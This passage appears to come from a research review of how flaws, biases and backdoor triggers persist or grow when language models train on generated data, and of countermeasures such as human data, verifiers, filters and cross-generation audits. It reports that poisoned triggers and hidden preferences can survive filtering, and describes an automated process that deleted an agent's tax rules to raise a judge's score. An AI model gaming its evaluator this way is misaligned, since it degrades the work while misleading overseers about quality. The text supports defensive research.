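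Dolezal and colleagues tested six suspected effects of AI text on the web. According to The Decoder, only two held up: web text had become more similar in meaning and more positive in tone. Later models trained on that text could become more cheerful without any developer having chosen it, but the study did not test this.

### Which flaws get noticed

Publicly reported cases are a poor sample of all flaws because they tend to be the conspicuous ones. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins because a researcher happened to remember the strange word, which was easy to search for. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports on swearing, another conspicuous habit, which models mostly show when they are stuck on a task. A subtler change, such as a model no longer using a slightly odd metaphor, would probably go unreported.

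Selective reporting can make growth look far more common than it is. Suppose 100 small flaws enter the training data of various models, and 10 grow while 90 fade. If people notice and report five of the growing flaws and one of the fading ones, five of the six reported cases (83 percent) show growth, although only 10 percent of all the flaws grew.

Flaws can also grow unnoticed, so this could happen more often than the published cases suggest. A gradual rise in dangerous medical advice, for example, would not show up in counts of any particular word.

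## Tests of measures that stop a flaw from growing

Because developers may miss some flaws, they can try to design the loop to keep flaws from growing. Researchers have tested several ways to do this, but mostly to prevent model collapse, and they usually measured general quality. A method that keeps quality high may still leave a seed flaw in place.

### Keeping the earlier data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known comparison of replacement and accumulation in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, and the next model trained from scratch on either that dataset alone (replacement) or the original data and everything generated so far (accumulation). With replacement, the models became steadily worse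 at predicting stories from the original collection. With accumulation, they stayed as good or improved. Larger training sets explain only part of the difference, because models trained on replacement data that grew just as fast still got worse, though more slowly.

The researchers also analysed a simple statistical model in which each generation fits a linear formula to the earlier data. If *c* is the first model's expected error, the error of generation *n* is

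replacement: *c* · *n*

accumulation: *c* · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The tenth generation's error is 10*c* with replacement and 1.55*c* with accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65*c* in any generation. The *i*-th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it is added, so its random errors have little influence.

The same formula shows why accumulation does not remove a seed flaw. Its first term, the error from the seed data, never shrinks because every later batch comes from a model that has already learned that error. If the seed data make predictions three units too high, later generations' predictions will also be three units too high on average. Accumulation only keeps new random errors from building up. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise finds that accumulation cannot make a model better over successive rounds.

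Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each generation, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, also tested loops in which each generation trains on a fixed-size sample of that data. Quality declined slowly in these loops. The amount of seed data in each sample also shrinks as generated data accumulates. Once a loop has added nine generated batches, each as large as the seed set, only about a tenth of each sample is seed data. The rest comes from the generated batches, which may contain copies of the flaw.

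### Adding fresh human data

Fresh human data can remove a seed flaw if the people who write them do not share it. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, worked out how much weight such data should get when each round combines them with the previous model's output. Suppose the task is to estimate an average, and one batch of human data alone gives an error variance of *v*. If the generated batch is equally large and the human data get weight *w*, the long-run variance *V* satisfies

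*V* = *w*²·*v* + (1 − *w*)²·(*V* + *v*)

The best weight for the human data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives a variance of 0.62*v*. Equal weights give 0.67*v*, so weighting matters little here. It matters more when there is nine times as much generated data as human data, where pooling them gives 0.53*v* and the best weight, about 0.28, gives 0.28*v*. To apply such weights, developers must know which data a model wrote.

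In this example, a bias that occurs only in the seed data shrinks each round to 1 − *w* times its previous size. At a weight of 0.618, less than 1 percent of it remains after five rounds. But if all the human data share the bias, the model ends up with the same bias at any weight above zero.

Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, prove a more general version for loops that accumulate data and receive fresh human data every round. The model approaches the distribution of the human data equally fast whether that distribution is correct or has a fixed bias. If people gradually correct the bias, the model also approaches the true distribution, but the human share of the data limits how fast. With a human share α, the upper bound on the error falls no faster than *t*^−α over *t* rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes at least four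 times as many rounds at a share of one half, and at least 1,024 times as many at one tenth. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, the measured speeds broadly matched the theory.

They also ran a language model with 125 million parameters through 50 rounds of training on Wikipedia text. With 10 percent human text in each round, the output stayed varied and the model kept getting better at predicting unseen articles. Without human text, almost all variety disappeared. The test contained no planted bias, so it did not measure whether human text stops a bias from growing. Even for quality, 10 percent is not a safe rule, because *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that the required amount of human data is larger than earlier work implied.

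The GPT-2 experiment by Wang, Wu and colleagues did measure bias. The retained news articles shifted the generated text towards their own political balance. In the same experiment, deliberate overfitting did not stop bias from growing.

### Checking answers against something outside the model

A program that runs generated code, or a proof checker, can reject errors that the model would otherwise keep repeating. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argued that selecting data this way can prevent collapse. A training loop without an outside check has little to correct its errors. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that when one model writes the tasks, solves them and grades the solutions, all three steps draw on the same pretrained parameters. They cite a loop that drifted towards trivial tasks, such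 as a function that returns its input unchanged.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses how an outside verifier's own flaws affect a model over many rounds. In its theory, the model estimates unknown quantities, and the verifier rejects generated examples that lie too far from its own estimate. Filtering helps at first by removing random errors, but in the long run the model converges on the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but does not change the end point.

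Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier believes it is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly flawed seed | 14 | 12.5 | 11.75 | 11.09 | 11 |
| Nearly sound seed | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 10.98 | 11 |

The verifier removes most of the large flaw that came from the seed data, but it makes the model that had almost no flaw worse. In both cases, the verifier's own flaw replaces the one from the seed data.

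Yi and colleagues then trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a classifier kept the most realistic tenth of the generated pictures. Their measured distance from real pictures fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real pictures. With weaker classifiers, the generator stopped improving early or got worse. In a test with news summaries, a small language model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, but the filter in that test compared each summary with a human-written one. Neither test tracked a deliberately planted flaw.

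A good checker may compensate for poor starting data. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes a training procedure that reaches an optimal model even if almost all the non-generated data are poor. Yi and colleagues note that this result assumes a reliable measure of quality, which developers have more often for code or arithmetic than for advice or political news. Even a reliable check catches only the flaws it tests for. In the light puzzle by Ren and colleagues, the check removed most of the errors but not the planted leaning.

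### When the checker shares the model's mistakes

Where no program can test an answer, developers often use another language model, or the same one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60 percent of a model's answers are right and the checker accepts 90 percent of those. If it also accepts 30 percent of the wrong answers, 82 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it shares many of the model's mistakes and accepts 70 percent of the wrong answers, the gain is only 6 points.

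Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, checking answers helped least when models checked their own and most when the checker came from a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. These experiments selected answers without retraining any model, so they show what a filter would let through but not how repeated training on the filtered answers would affect a model.

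A lenient checker could produce similar results without sharing any mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates leniency from shared mistakes. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Models were still more likely to accept their own errors after accounting for lenient checkers and for errors that are hard for anyone to spot.

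A checker from another company can also miss many errors. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check Qwen2.5 models' solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12 percent of the wrong solutions from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, and 55 percent of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model's mistakes were probably subtler. A filter that works in an early round could therefore start to fail as the model improves.

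On harder problems, a model with 7 billion parameters gave wrong answers 39 percent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 42 percent of those, so about 16 percent of all the answers were wrong but accepted. The stronger GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5 percent of the wrong answers, but it rejected 46 percent of all answers, more than the 39 percent that were wrong. Rajput and colleagues count this as a failure because every rejection in their system means paying for an expensive model. For someone filtering training data, losing some correct answers may be acceptable, unless the lost answers are all of one kind.

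### Filters and thinly spread flaws

Some flaws in the biographies that Proskurina and colleagues generated are much easier to detect than others. By the fifth round, a biography of a dietitian ended with remnants of web pages such as "Read more" and listed degrees that appeared to be invented. A keyword filter could delete the remnants, but detecting such degrees would require checking facts about the person. No filter that checks one biography at a time could detect that too many of the nurses are women.

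Filtering out every visible example of a behaviour may not remove the behaviour itself. The Google DeepMind team's model still often validated users' feelings after such filtering, and the owl preference passed through lists of numbers.

*Perplexity filters* keep or reject text based on how well a model predicts it. *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* (Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) tested them on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model generated three billion tokens, and the researchers continued its training on the most predictable, middle or least predictable third.

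| Further training on | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 59.9 |
| Generated text, unfiltered | 59.5 |
| Most predictable third | 59.8 |
| Middle third | 59.9 |
| Least predictable third | 59.5 |
| Human-selected training text | 60.6 |

Filtering at best preserved the original score. The experiment did not include a planted flaw, but judging from the mechanism, a filter that keeps predictable text might remove an odd trigger string, because the string is unpredictable. The same filter would favour text containing a bias the model has already learned, because that text is more predictable to the model.

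A judge model can look for subtler problems, but its errors then affect the loop's results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions to raise its score from a judge. One test case had the wrong label, so the agent lost points for correctly reporting missing tax clauses. In response, the process deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job.

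Selecting data by a narrow standard causes a different problem. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) shows that when an organisation selects generated data using only its own small dataset, the data loses variety over the rounds. Using references from several organisations reduced the damage.

### Changing or removing the seed data

Adding seeds dilutes a mistake in any one of them. Doubling Self-Instruct's 175 seed instructions would reduce the share of its prompts for new tasks that contain a given seed from 3.4 percent to 1.7 percent. But it would not dilute a bias that the new seeds share with the old ones.

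Using several teachers works in a similar way. If one of four teachers shows a flaw in 20 percent of its answers and the others never do, the flaw appears in 5 percent of the combined data. If all four share it, the figure stays at 20 percent. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) trained Llama models on answers written by one model, several models or people. Answers from several models preserved more of the variety in the students' output than answers from one. All three kinds of training made the students less likely to prefer their own writing when acting as judges, with human answers having the largest effect and answers from a single model the smallest. The study ran one round of training and did not plant a flaw.

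Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, remove the seed data altogether. Their method splits ordinary text into paragraphs with a question mark, which it treats as questions, and paragraphs without one, which it treats as answers. It then trains two copies of a base model together:

1. One copy writes an answer to each real question.
2. The other copy learns to reconstruct the real question from that answer.
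3. The second copy then writes a question for each real answer.
4. The first copy learns to reconstruct the real answer from that question.

Every training target is text from the collection that the base model has lightly rewritten. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.2 on four benchmarks after this training. Methods that started from seed examples averaged at most 50.8, and training on the complete human- or GPT-4-written pairs averaged 55.0.

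Shen and colleagues argue that seed data can pass on biases of style and topic, but their published scores measure accuracy, not bias. The method also starts from existing data. In that comparison the data was Alpaca-GPT4, a set of instructions and answers, and a flaw in them would become a training target. The base model writes the other half of each pair, so its own biases enter too.

Removing the seed can remove a mistake like the *Dr. No* answer but leave the base model's biases in place, such as GPT-2's lean to the right. Restarting from the original model each round nearly eliminated the growth of planted traits in the DPO experiments by Roe and colleagues, but it would not help with such a bias, because the original model already has it. Measuring how much the seed contributes would require running the same loop with a flawed seed, a corrected seed and no seed, and comparing the flaw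 in each case. The Cycle-Instruct experiments did not include this comparison.

### How many prompts an audit needs

Developers can also give every generation the same test prompts and compare its answers with those of the original model. The number of prompts required for each model is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the old and new rates of the flaw. The constants limit false alarms to 5 percent and give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change.

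For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the formula gives about 2,300 prompts. With only 200, the old model would produce about two flawed answers and the new one about four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For a rise from 10 to 20 percent, 196 prompts are enough. The formula treats the two sets of answers as independent. If the new model repeats all of the old model's flawed answers and adds others, about 800 prompts given to both models can be enough for the rise from 1 to 2 percent.

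Only prompts that could bring out the flaw count toward the sample size. If only a tenth of a general test's questions concern countries, the test needs 23,000 questions to include 2,300 relevant ones.

The choice of baseline matters even more. If a flaw doubles from 1 to 2 percent over ten generations at a steady rate, each generation raises it by only about 7 percent of its current value. Detecting the first increase, from 1 to 1.07 percent, would take more than 300,000 prompts, while detecting the full increase by comparing the tenth generation with the original would take 2,300.

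An audit also needs a checker that is not part of the training loop. When Rajput and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on corrections of its rejected answers, the loop's own checker measured an error rate of about 3 percent throughout. The true rate ranged from 14 to 32 percent, while a copy without this training stayed near 13 percent. They ran the training only once, but chance can't easily explain a gap this large.

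Finally, developers need to repeat the audit in several contexts, with a separate sample for each, because changing the system prompt can hide a preference and the position of a trigger can hide a backdoor.

The table combines these results with the earlier experiments on planted flaws. "Tested" means an experiment checked for that kind of flaw with the measure in place, sometimes for only one round. "Inferred" means the entry follows from theory or a related test.

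| Measure | Errors | Biases | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all earlier data | Tested: wrong sums stayed in the data, and accuracy on them fell | Tested: text moved towards the retained articles | Inferred: poisoned examples remain |
| Add fresh human data | Inferred: errors fade if people do not repeat them | Tested in simulations: the model follows any bias in the fresh data | Tested: some triggers weakened, others survived |
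| Check against an outside source | Tested: removed most errors in a puzzle | Tested: left a bias that did not affect correctness | Unknown |
| Filter by keyword | Inferred: catches only errors with fixed wording | Tested: limited a visible habit but missed a hidden preference | Tested: removing known trigger words weakened transfer |
| Filter by perplexity | Unknown | Inferred: may favour biases the model has learned | Inferred: may remove odd strings |
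| Filter with a judge model | Tested: missed 5 to 55 percent of wrong answers | Tested: slowed a drift towards regular grammar | Unknown |
| Use several teachers | Unknown | Tested: less self-preference than with one teacher | Unknown |
| Use no seed data | Inferred: removes errors in the seeds but not in other text | Unknown | Inferred: removes triggers in the seeds but not in other text |
| Compare generations | Inferred: detects growth with enough relevant prompts | Tested: detected growth that some quality scores missed | Tested: missed triggers placed in the wrong position |
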